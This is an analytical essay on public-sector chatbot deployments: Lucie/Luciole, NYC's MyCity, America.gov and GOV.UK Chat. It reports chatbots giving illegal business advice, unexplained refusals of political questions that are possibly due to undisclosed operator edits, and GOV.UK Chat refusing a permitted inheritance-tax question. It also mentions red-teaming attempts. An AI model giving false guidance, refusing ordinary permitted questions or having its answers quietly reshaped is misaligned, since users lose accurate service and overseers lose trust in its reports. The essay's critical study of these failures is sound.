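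Linagora also wanted the public's questions as training material. French examples are scarcer than English ones, which partly explains why the developers had used answers from ChatGPT and Gemma. Michel-Marie Maudet, Linagora's general director, has said the episode drew interest to the project's open data. This may be true, but he has an obvious reason to look for a benefit.

The consequences also affected people who had not made the decision. Academia Sinica had to explain that its model was unrelated to TAIDE, whose developers had done nothing wrong. In France, Tivoli called Lucie a waste of public money in *Intelligence artificielle*, another written question published on 4 February 2025. He asked whether the minister would change how the state selects projects and end its partnerships with the company. Calling the base model and its data a waste was unfair, because both remained useful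 after the site closed. But a publicly funded research group can damage support for other people's projects as well as its own.

#### Whether an invited trial would have worked

Linagora could have published the weights and data in January but opened the chat site only to invited users, with a plain statement of what Lucie could not do. How well this would have served the project depends on which aim mattered most.

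An invited trial would have found faults nearly as well as a public release. If 200 teachers, librarians and students had each asked 20 questions, the team would have had 4,000 answers to examine, and the most embarrassing errors would probably have appeared on the first morning. Some of those invited should be people who will try to provoke bad answers, since other volunteers may never think to test whether the chatbot will imitate Hitler.

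It is less clear whether a public release helps with collecting training data. A public site brings in many more questions, but someone still has to supply good answers to train on, and Lucie's answers were what needed improvement. The questions also change once people treat the site as a joke. Two days of questions about goats and cow's eggs would be useful for testing how a model handles false premises, but they are a poor guide to what pupils need.

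Developers can ask more of invited users, such as correcting answers, comparing two replies or writing their own examples, and can get their agreement beforehand to publish the results. One of the data sets used for CKIP-Llama-2-7b, dolly-15k, is a precedent. Employees of Databricks, an American software company, wrote its roughly 15,000 examples, though Global Voices mistakenly describes it as a mainland Chinese collection. If 500 volunteers had written 30 examples each for Linagora, they would have produced as many in French, a valuable set though a small one by current standards.

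An invited trial is worst at generating publicity. Few newspapers would have covered a closed test of a model with 7 billion weights. If Linagora mainly wanted attention for its open data, the public site provided it, though the company evidently regretted the other consequences.

A label without the restriction would have helped less. Academia Sinica's model was described as a beta version, but that did not protect anyone. Users can tell from "beta" that a product is unfinished, but not which answers to distrust. A label such as "Lucie often gets simple sums wrong and is not ready for use in schools" would have been more useful, and whoever ran the education ministry's account might have hesitated to promote a site that displayed it. Even a precise label would not have stopped the jokes, because screenshots leave out the warnings.

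After closing the site, Linagora adopted much of this plan. The page let people sign up to test Lucie later, and Maudet told CNN that the team would update the model and try it in a private beta before any public relaunch. An invited trial would have taken little extra work in January, since it needed the same site with a list of users.

### From Lucie to Luciole

Lucie's developers later built a new family of models called Luciole. Linagora's slide deck *OpenLLM France* (January 2026) presents them as fully open, with French making up about 30 percent of their training data. It describes the instruction training of Lucie 1.1 as "light".

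Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1, an instruct model with 8 billion weights, had much more fine-tuning than Lucie. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1*, the developers first trained the base model on 2.6 million examples in which the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers, then on 2.1 million examples without the reasoning. Finally, they added preference training, which Lucie had lacked, using direct preference optimisation. Each of the 284,000 examples in this stage pairs a better answer to a prompt with a worse one, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the better one.

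France 2030 funded Lucie through the public investment bank Bpifrance. The developers report that the model performs about as well as other open instruct models of its size and beats most open multilingual ones at following instructions in French.

The developers are also more open about the model's limits. They warn in the model card's section on risks that it can produce false answers and would need more training for mathematics or programming. They advise anyone who wants to use it in a product to test it thoroughly for that purpose first. This is reasonable advice from a team that publishes weights, but it leaves the release gate to whoever builds the product. If the education ministry wants a version of Luciole for schools, the ministry or its contractor will have to test the finished service with teachers before pupils use it.

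Luciole still lacks the French instruction examples that lucie.chat was supposed to help collect. Its developers trained the instruct model almost entirely on English examples, even though the base model had learned from a large amount of French. They plan to use more French in later versions and measure whether it helps. Teachers in an invited trial could write some of the French examples and tell the developers which of Luciole's answers they would not want a pupil to read.

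## New York's MyCity chatbot and the federal America.gov chatbot

Academia Sinica and Linagora closed their chat sites within days of the first embarrassing answers, but New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online for 22 months after journalists showed it was telling businesses they could break the law. On its first day, the federal government's America.gov chatbot began refusing questions it had answered earlier that day, and officials did not tell reporters why.

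Both governments offered chatbots that ran on companies' models. New York used Microsoft's AI service, and America.gov uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Because each government offered the service through its own website, it could close that website at any time.

### MyCity

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023, though city auditors date its launch to September. It was part of MyCity, a programme to bring the city's online services together, and answered business owners' questions about local rules. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

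In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published tests of the MyCity chatbot that it had run with THE CITY, a local newsroom. The chatbot told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third nearly always is. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage. These were severe errors, because an employer who followed the advice on tips would have broken the law and taken money from staff.

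The city left the chatbot online. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", but said that his team would fix them and that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that she said had made bad mistakes early on and was now "almost perfected". The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that it had clearly marked the chatbot as a beta product and warned users to check the answers, and that it was collecting feedback to improve it. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, thought the city was releasing unproven software without oversight, which she called "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the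 law*.

Earlier that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had set a much stricter standard when he told a panel that a government could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time". He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. If the city had made Kim's standard its criterion for withdrawal, it would have had to close the chatbot within weeks.

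Instead, the city changed the warnings. The page had already said that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text called it a beta product and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. On 2 April a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it said yes, contradicting the new warning.

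As with Academia Sinica's "beta" label, users could not tell from the warning which answers to distrust. A shopkeeper could check an answer by following the links beside it, but if she had to read the official page every time, the chatbot was no more useful to her than a search engine.

#### Whether the trial improved the chatbot

The city's argument for a labelled trial has some merit, because real users ask questions that testers never think of, as Lucie's developers discovered. But a chatbot improves only if someone reads its answers, corrects the faults and tests it again, and the city had 20 months to do this before its auditors reported.

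According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the office reviewed the chatbot's answers in weekly reports and ranked the problems by priority. Most of the failures the auditors describe from 2025 were refusals. The chatbot sometimes replied that it had no information when asked about business licences or trash collection. Such refusals are a nuisance, but far less dangerous than telling an employer to take tips. The city may have fixed the worst answers, but the auditors published no separate results for the questions they repeated from press reports.

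The chatbot was still unreliable. The auditors asked it twice whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line. It first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result, as could word order. The chatbot gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a full one about camps for a "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. The office's own review found that the chatbot had not answered 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was.

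By then the chatbot also covered more subjects, because in March 2025 the office had added material from 311, the city's general information service. A staged deployment would have required reliable answers about business rules before this expansion. New York's beta was open to everyone, whereas Britain tested GOV.UK Chat in several restricted trials between 2023 and 2026.

The office and the auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, and much of the dispute was about what to divide by.

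| Measure | The technology office's figure | The auditors' figure | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | The auditors divided by all the questions asked; the office used a different count of recorded prompts |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The office divided by all questions; the auditors divided by the 70 people who left a rating |

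Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 people who left a rating left a negative one. Those 50 ratings equal about 2.3 percent of the questions and 71 percent of the ratings, so the two sides were apparently describing the same complaints. Neither percentage measures quality well. Annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, which makes 71 percent too high, and the office's 2.3 percent treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

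The accuracy figures are more useful, but they don't separate refusals from false answers. The auditors' range would mean that about 80 to 170 of the roughly 1,100 questions a month didn't get an accurate answer. The city could reasonably have kept the chatbot if nearly all of those were refusals, but should have closed it if ten were false statements about employment law.

The city could easily have found out by grading every answer. In those two months the chatbot received about 35 questions a day, so one specialist spending three minutes on each answer could have graded them all in under two hours a day. After 12 weeks the city would have had about 3,000 graded answers, enough to expose most faults that affect one answer in 1,000.

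The trial therefore had plenty of time, but officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The trial had no end date or pass mark, so no result could show that it had failed. When the auditors recommended structured red-teaming, the office replied that it already did this and sent a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations.

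#### How the chatbot closed

In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named closing it as a possible way to save money. A member of his transition team had suggested this after reading the press investigation. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended", with directions to the city's main website. The notice did not correct the chatbot's earlier advice that employers could take workers' tips.

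Mamdani said the chatbot cost about half a million dollars, and The Markup reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. Its running costs were unclear. Closing it made little difference to the city's $12 billion budget gap. The whole MyCity programme had cost more than $100 million by October 2025, but most of that was not spent on the chatbot.

The city would have lost little by closing the chatbot in April 2024, because the official pages it drew on were already online and staff could have pointed visitors to them. An election and a search for savings finally led the city to close it. Adams had announced the chatbot as proof of modern government, so he had good reason to keep it, and his successor had an incentive to blame him for it. A withdrawal criterion would have let Adams close it without first admitting that the whole idea was a mistake.

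### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, the site answers questions about federal benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, drawing on more than 29,000 official sources. People can use it without an account, speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, and upload agency letters to ask what they mean. The site describes itself as politically neutral and advises visitors to double-check important information.

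Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the site's development. At launch it could only give information, and Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, notes that it was not yet connected to agencies' own services. Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of those services with the site, Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. From 2027, people are supposed to be able to use it to apply for a passport or enrol in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

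#### What reporters saw

Reporters immediately asked the America.gov chatbot about politics, and its first answers contradicted Trump on several subjects (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It said that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions.

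Some of the chatbot's answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, it said it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions. Katz (2026), in *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, also reported the refusals that afternoon.

The next day, Lotz (2026) and her colleagues at Axios got different answers at different times, according to her article *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. The news agency AFP asked about election fraud that day and got a refusal, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Two days later, the newsletter writer Bruce (2026) got plain answers again, according to *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*.

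| Time | Questions | What the chatbot did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | 2020 election | Answered from official records | Weissert |
| 29 September, during the launch event | 2020 election, impeachments, convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | 2020 election, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused for some users; a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden won in 2020 | Lotz |
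| 30 September | Fraud in 2020; whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Refused the first; corrected the second | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | The same questions as at 9:15 | Answered much as at launch | Lotz |
| 2 October | 2020 election, including fraud | Answered from official records | Bruce |

#### Whether somebody changed it

Fortune's headline said the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, and Legum wrote that someone had "censored" it. AFP called the cause unclear, which fits the published evidence better.

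There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that these questions may be close to what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers them may be random. Gemini and Grok may also respond differently to the same question. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours, so people may receive a reply generated earlier for someone else.

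Chance alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. Lotz got refusals on three questions, and an editor in New Jersey who asked the same questions got refusals too. If each reply had an independent 50% chance of being a refusal, all six would be refusals only once in 64 tries. Something probably made the refusals persist for a while. The stored answers could have repeated one accidental refusal to everyone who asked the same question in the next two hours, or a new instruction could have reached only some of the servers.

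The timing and the wording make an edit plausible. The first refusals came while the president was on stage and the chatbot's answers were embarrassing him. One refusal mentioned "election results", although a model can easily pick up such words from the question. Democrats were already using the answers. Senator Adam Schiff called one of them "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought probability might be the cause but said the guardrails could also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

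However, if an official did try to stop the chatbot from contradicting Trump, the attempt had limited effect. The chatbot continued to correct his claim about inflation, and by the following afternoon it was again saying that Biden had won.

Officials could have settled the question by publishing the chatbot's instructions. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration (GSA) did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the guardrails. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas said its first analyses found generally evidence-based answers, even where official records contradicted the administration. Those analyses covered only the first day and provide little evidence about whether the chatbot gives the right deadline for a Medicare application.

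The service has continued since the episode. Will (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* that the head of the GSA discussed it at a Google conference on 20 October.

### What the federal rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two relevant memoranda in 2025. M-25-21, issued in April, covers how agencies use AI, and M-26-04, issued in December, covers the language models they buy. Neither applies to cities such as New York.

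M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely benefits and risks in writing. If the vendor won't reveal how a model works, the agency can test it by sending it questions and checking the answers.

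After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who oversee it, and offer a remedy or appeal to the people it affects. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum also exempts pilots, but only if they are limited in size and duration. An open-ended beta like New York's would be hard to fit into that exemption.

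America.gov's status as high-impact depends on how one reads "decisions or actions". If the phrase covers only government decisions, it excludes a chatbot that explains the rules, because an official still handles each application. The chatbot could well be included if the phrase also covers what members of the public do. Someone who reads that she is too late to apply for a benefit, and so doesn't apply, has lost access to it because of the output. The agency could reply that it told her to double-check, so the answer was not her "principal basis". That argument is convenient for the agency, since a single sentence on the page would then release it from most of the testing duties.

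The narrow reading will be harder to defend in 2027, once people file applications through the site. A mistake could then put the wrong information on a form or stop someone from submitting it. The sensible course is to treat the service as high-impact now, so that the team has test results and a monitoring system before the first application goes through.

The memorandum requires agencies to discontinue a system that performs badly, but this is still weaker than a withdrawal criterion because each agency decides what counts as bad. For the requirement to work at night or during a launch event, the agency would have to set a threshold, such as two severe errors in a week's sample of 500 answers, and name the person who switches the chatbot off.

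None of this would have helped much on 29 September, because a chatbot that declines to say who won an election doesn't deny anyone a benefit. M-26-04, which carries out Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI", is more relevant. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy, and ideological neutrality, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers.

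A chatbot that says Biden won in 2020 satisfies the first principle. A refusal to answer is harder to classify because it contains no false statement, but a model that will not report a certified election result is hardly putting historical accuracy first. The greater weakness is that agencies enforce the principles through contracts, which bind Google or xAI but not the agencies' own staff. If an agency's staff edit the system prompt, the supplier has not breached its contract, and the agency is unlikely to object to its own edit. Neither memorandum requires the agency to tell the public about the edit.

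### How to tell a correction from a convenient change

Judging a change by who benefits gives the wrong result in some cases. At launch, the America.gov chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense. Trump had signed an order in 2025 aimed at renaming the department the Department of War. Mentioning that order would have pleased the president, but it would also have made the answer more complete. Readers could have checked the order to see why the answer had changed.

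Restricting a chatbot's subjects can also be legitimate. New York told visitors to ask only about city government, and a federal service that handles passports has no obvious need to discuss elections. If America.gov's team had published a rule against answering questions about past elections before the launch, critics might have found it timid but could not have called it interference. The same rule, introduced without announcement while the president was speaking, looks like protection for him. The team could have decided in advance, since "Who won the 2020 election?" is one of the first questions any reporter would ask a chatbot from this administration.

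The most useful evidence for telling a correction from a convenient change is a criterion that the operator published before anyone knew which answers it would affect. A correction fixes a fault that anyone can confirm by repeating the test against that criterion, whereas the operator justifies a convenient change only afterwards, if at all.

New York City policy required web pages to respond within three seconds on average, and within five seconds 90% of the time. The city technology office's own tests found that its chat button took more than 24 seconds to load. The office then classified this as a "complex" transaction, for which the limits were 30 and 50 seconds. The New York City Comptroller replied that clicking a button without asking anything is a simple transaction. The city had written limits, but the office that had to meet them could choose which ones applied after it had seen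 the test results.

Outsiders could run a second check, for equal treatment, by asking about the 2016 and 2020 elections in the same words, or about the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, and comparing how often the chatbot refuses. Because the answers vary, one screenshot proves very little. Suppose the chatbot normally refuses a question one time in 20, and a new instruction raises this to one in two. A tester who asks 20 times and reports a change at five or more refusals would miss the change less than 1 percent of the time, and would report a change when there was none in about one of every 400 such tests. On America.gov, the tester would have to wait more than two hours between questions, or vary the wording, to avoid getting a stored answer.

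A rule can treat both parties alike and still favor one side. A ban on all questions about election results, for example, mainly helps a politician who disputes a result, so the date of the rule matters as well as its wording.

### What a public change log would record

A change log is a dated list of the edits an operator makes to a service. Users discovered the unauthorised line about Musk and Trump in February 2025 because Grok revealed its instructions in its replies. xAI began publishing those instructions only in May, after the second incident. Lotz reports that America.gov's chatbot refused to share its instructions with Axios.

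For a government chatbot, each entry would need the following.

| Entry | What it would have told people about America.gov on 29 and 30 September |
|---|---|
| When the change started and ended, and what share of users received it | Whether an edit coincided with the refusals, and why New Jersey and Arkansas got different answers |
| Which layer changed: model, prompt, documents, filters or stored answers | Whether the cause lay with the supplier or the government |
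| The old and new wording | Whether the instruction named elections, or only "political commentary" |
| The reason, with the published criterion or official source behind it | Whether the rule existed before the launch |
| Who asked for the change and who approved it | Whether the request came from the technical team or a political office |
| Test results before and after, including questions whose answers should stay the same | Whether the team knew it would block questions about official records |
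| Earlier answers that were wrong, and what the operator did for people who relied on them | Little in this case, but a great deal if the fault had been a Medicare deadline |

A log showing no edits on 29 September would also have been informative, because people could have concluded that chance, stored answers or a difference between the two models was to blame. That conclusion is only reliable if officials can't leave entries out, so the software that deploys a change should log it automatically, and nobody should be able to delete the entry later.

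The documents a chatbot draws on need as much attention as its prompt. When America.gov answered the question about climate change, it cited federal climate-science pages. If an agency rewrote those pages, the answer would change even if nobody had changed the chatbot itself. There are too many sources, 29,000, for anyone to write up each edit by hand, but software can compare today's collection with yesterday's and list what was added, removed or changed. New York's office told its auditors that it kept updating the chatbot's underlying data and that this might be one reason the answers varied, which the auditors could have checked if they had had a log of the updates.

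The log should also include changes by the supplier, since a company can update a model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If a service uses two models, each stored conversation should record which one answered. Otherwise the operator may know that something changed but not which users it affected.

Publishing exact filter rules would help people evade them, and an urgent fix should not wait for a written explanation. The operator could immediately publish the time and layer of each change, with a general reason, and withhold the sensitive wording for a fixed period. An inspector general, the independent auditor inside a federal agency, could see the full text from the start. Rules about elections, impeachments and court convictions carry no such security risk, so the operator could publish their wording the same day.

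## GOV.UK Chat, tested in stages from 2023 to 2026

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's main website, GOV.UK, tested GOV.UK Chat on limited groups for more than two years before opening it to every user of the GOV.UK phone app. New York, by contrast, opened its chatbot to everyone and set no end date for the trial. GOV.UK Chat covers tax, benefits, driving, visas and most other subjects people contact the government about. GDS runs the service and can close it, but the service relies on a company's language model, first OpenAI's and now Anthropic's.

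### From a dozen users to half a million

| Stage | Who could use it | How many took part | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited test, late 2023 | A dozen users, then 1,000 invited ones | 157 answered the survey | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| Private beta on the website, from November 2024 | Business users on a waiting list | 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the start |
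| Trial in the app, late 2025 | Up to 2,000 testers for four weeks | 641 people asked 2,670 questions | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Soft launch, 26 March 2026 | Every user of the app, without publicity | More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in about seven weeks | Claude |
| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Every user of the app | The app had 563,000 registered users | Claude |

The 2023 test had five phases of about two weeks each. Only civil servants took part in the first three, and staff from across government tried to make the system misbehave. When outside users joined, nearly 70 percent of those who answered a survey found the replies useful, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The survey had 157 responses, so the margin of error is about seven points.

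Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than a site like GOV.UK requires. The system could not process some long pages, and it occasionally invented facts, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS learned this while only invited users had access, which limited who could be harmed.

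GDS kept the service closed at that point and added filters and an introduction that warns of mistakes. Specialists at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, scored answers as the team improved them. In November 2024, GDS began a private beta for people who run businesses, with links on selected business pages. GDS estimated in *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it would take four weeks to gather enough data. The beta was limited to 15,000 people, according to ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024).

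This beta was almost certainly the "web pilot" whose results the Government Digital Service published in 2026, because its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) dates that pilot to 2024. If so, most participants came from business pages, and their questions are a poor guide to what pensioners or new parents will ask.

The web pilot showed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because it could not tell what a user meant. GDS then let it ask clarifying questions. GDS also moved the chatbot from OpenAI's models to Claude, so the team has already made one switch of the kind a department must make when it loses a supplier.

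The Government Digital Service (GDS) next ran the app trial, then soft-launched the chatbot without advertising it. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that people asked about 300 questions a day during the soft launch and that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the trial. Ministers announced the chatbot only after this stage, so GDS could have closed it before most people knew it existed if the answers had been bad. Users still have to choose to turn it on, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

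### How the chatbot answers a question

Suppose a mother types, "Will I lose tax-free childcare if I get a pay rise?" Software first rejects her message if it finds a telephone number, email address or card number. A language model then classifies the message, and the chatbot can greet her, decline to give advice, ask her to clarify or go on to a full answer. A first safety check blocks inappropriate questions.

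The system next looks for relevant official text. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and GDS uses about 100,000 of them, leaving out those likely to contain personal data. It splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Amazon's Titan model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Titan does the same with the mother's question, and the system picks the passages that match best. A second ranking favours current and relevant kinds of document, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

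Claude receives the question and the passages, with instructions to base its answer only on the passages. If they don't fully answer the question, it gives a partial answer. A second safety check again uses a language model, which checks the draft for personal advice, unsuitable language and poor quality. The mother then sees the answer, with links to its source pages.

If the search misses the passage that sets the income limit for tax-free childcare, Claude may write a fluent answer that leaves out the limit. The second safety check is unlikely to catch the omission, because every sentence in the draft may be polite, official and true.

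### The six criteria

After the early tests, GDS chose six criteria for judging changes to the chatbot. Each new version was meant to improve at least one without making the others worse.

| Criterion | What GDS means by it | How an answer about tax-free childcare could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK text that the system retrieved | It adds a rule that Claude learned elsewhere |
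| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope correctly | It describes a different benefit |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong income limit |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details | It leaves out the income limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It mentions the limit on Monday but not on Tuesday |
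| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It makes a joke about the parent's salary |

Groundedness is easier to check automatically than completeness, because it can be checked by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages. Checking completeness requires a reference for what else the answer should have contained, so GDS has a collection of questions with ideal answers and uses a language model to compare the chatbot's answers with them.

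*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's public record of how the system works, lists "factual precision" and "factual recall" among the measures. Precision usually means the share of the chatbot's statements that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts in the ideal answer that the chatbot included.

Suppose the ideal answer about childcare has five facts, and the chatbot gives four correctly but omits the income limit. Its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 80 percent. It would get the same scores if it included the limit but omitted the address of the application page, which the user can find through the links. Unless GDS gives some facts more weight than others, neither measure reflects that omitting the income limit could cost the user money.

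### What the pilots found

The web pilot included 99 remote usability tests, each with five timed tasks. Fifteen people kept diaries for a week, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) analysed 576 survey responses. Reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

GDS's first headline finding was that the chatbot gives people a faster way to get answers. Specifically, the published private beta results showed that it was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". People who already know what to type into the search box may gain little, but the chatbot has more to offer those who don't know the official terms or whose question spans several pages.

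In the app trial, 73 percent of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. GDS analysed 45 responses, and the percentages are consistent with 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the margins of error are about 13 and 14 percentage points, too wide to show whether users liked this version better than the 2023 one.

GDS counted 508 attempts across the two pilots to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and none succeeded. That is reassuring about ordinary misuse, but GDS would also have had more trouble counting attempts that fooled its filters.

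Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. The team is considering showing the start of an answer while Claude writes the rest. But the second safety check examines a finished draft, so GDS would have to redesign some of its checks first.

#### Where the 90 percent comes from

The chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76 percent in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90 percent. GDS has not said which answers the 90 percent is based on. They are most likely the 1,338 answers to in-scope questions that GDS reviewed in the app trial, because GDS calls 90 percent its latest figure and that trial was the most recent.

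For a random sample of 1,338 answers, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.6 points, so the true figure would be between about 88 and 92 percent. If GDS used the 1,084 pairs from the web pilot instead, the margin would be 1.8 points. Both margins are slightly too narrow because each tester in the app asked about four questions, and one person's questions tend to be similar.

A larger uncertainty is how accuracy varies by subject. GDS has published no breakdown by topic, although tax is one of the subjects people ask about most. If a quarter of the questions were about tax and the chatbot answered only 75 percent of those accurately, it could still reach 90 percent overall by answering 95 percent of the rest accurately.

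The chatbot also answered only 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 such questions received an accurate answer, nine received an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 received none.

### What the other 10 percent contains

GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. GDS says answers often fail this test because they address only part of the question. Many of these incomplete answers are probably harmless, but some omit the condition that decides whether a person qualifies.

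When the chatbot launched, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reported that Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, had criticised its tax answers in The Times. His examples included childcare and capital gains tax. *The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, describes the childcare exchange. A tester asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

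A £100,000 limit on adjusted net income applies to each parent separately, as a Treasury minister confirmed in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025). Adjusted net income includes salary, savings interest and rental income, but people can subtract some items, such as pension contributions.

The chatbot's conclusion may have been correct, since exactly £100,000 is not over the limit. But a parent with the same salary, the same rise and £50 of bank interest would be over it. She might be able to stay eligible by paying more into her pension. If she hadn't heard of the limit, she would not know to check her interest or her pension options.

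The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which GDS belongs to, disputed Neidle's criticism, telling National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. That is hard to accept if the exchange took place as reported. The answer may have reached the right conclusion, but it did not meet GDS's own criterion of factual completeness.

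#### What other testers found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who can't afford an adviser, tested the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about savings interest and a plainly wrong one about capital gains tax. The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to the tax. The rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a great deal.

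In another test, LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". Repayment depends on whether the person's total taxable income is above £35,000, which the chatbot suggested checking later in its answer. The answer might therefore pass a test of completeness but still mislead someone who read only the first line.

LITRG thought the accuracy of the tax answers was below 90 percent, though it acknowledged that its sample was small. The testers also chose their own questions, so their results can show that a fault exists but not how common it is.

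Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The chatbot gave the main allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but left out new rules on digital record-keeping for landlords with higher incomes. It explained those rules in detail when the tester asked about them directly, but a landlord who had never heard of them would not have thought to ask.

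Which? also found that the chatbot refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. GDS has told it not to give advice, yet it gave LITRG's imaginary pensioner a firm answer about her own money. It would be safer to answer the inheritance tax question and decline the pensioner's, because general information about inheritance tax is already on GOV.UK, while the answer to her question depended on income the chatbot had not asked about.

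Some gaps in the chatbot's answers come from its sources. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot does not use HMRC's manuals, which explain tax rules in more detail than the public guidance. Better retrieval therefore can't supply a condition that appears only in a manual.

#### Who pays for an omission

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025) makes users responsible for checking every answer. Someone who relies on a wrong answer about tax still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC can sometimes be bound by its incorrect advice if a taxpayer reasonably relied on it, but Which? considers this unlikely to help Chat users because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers.

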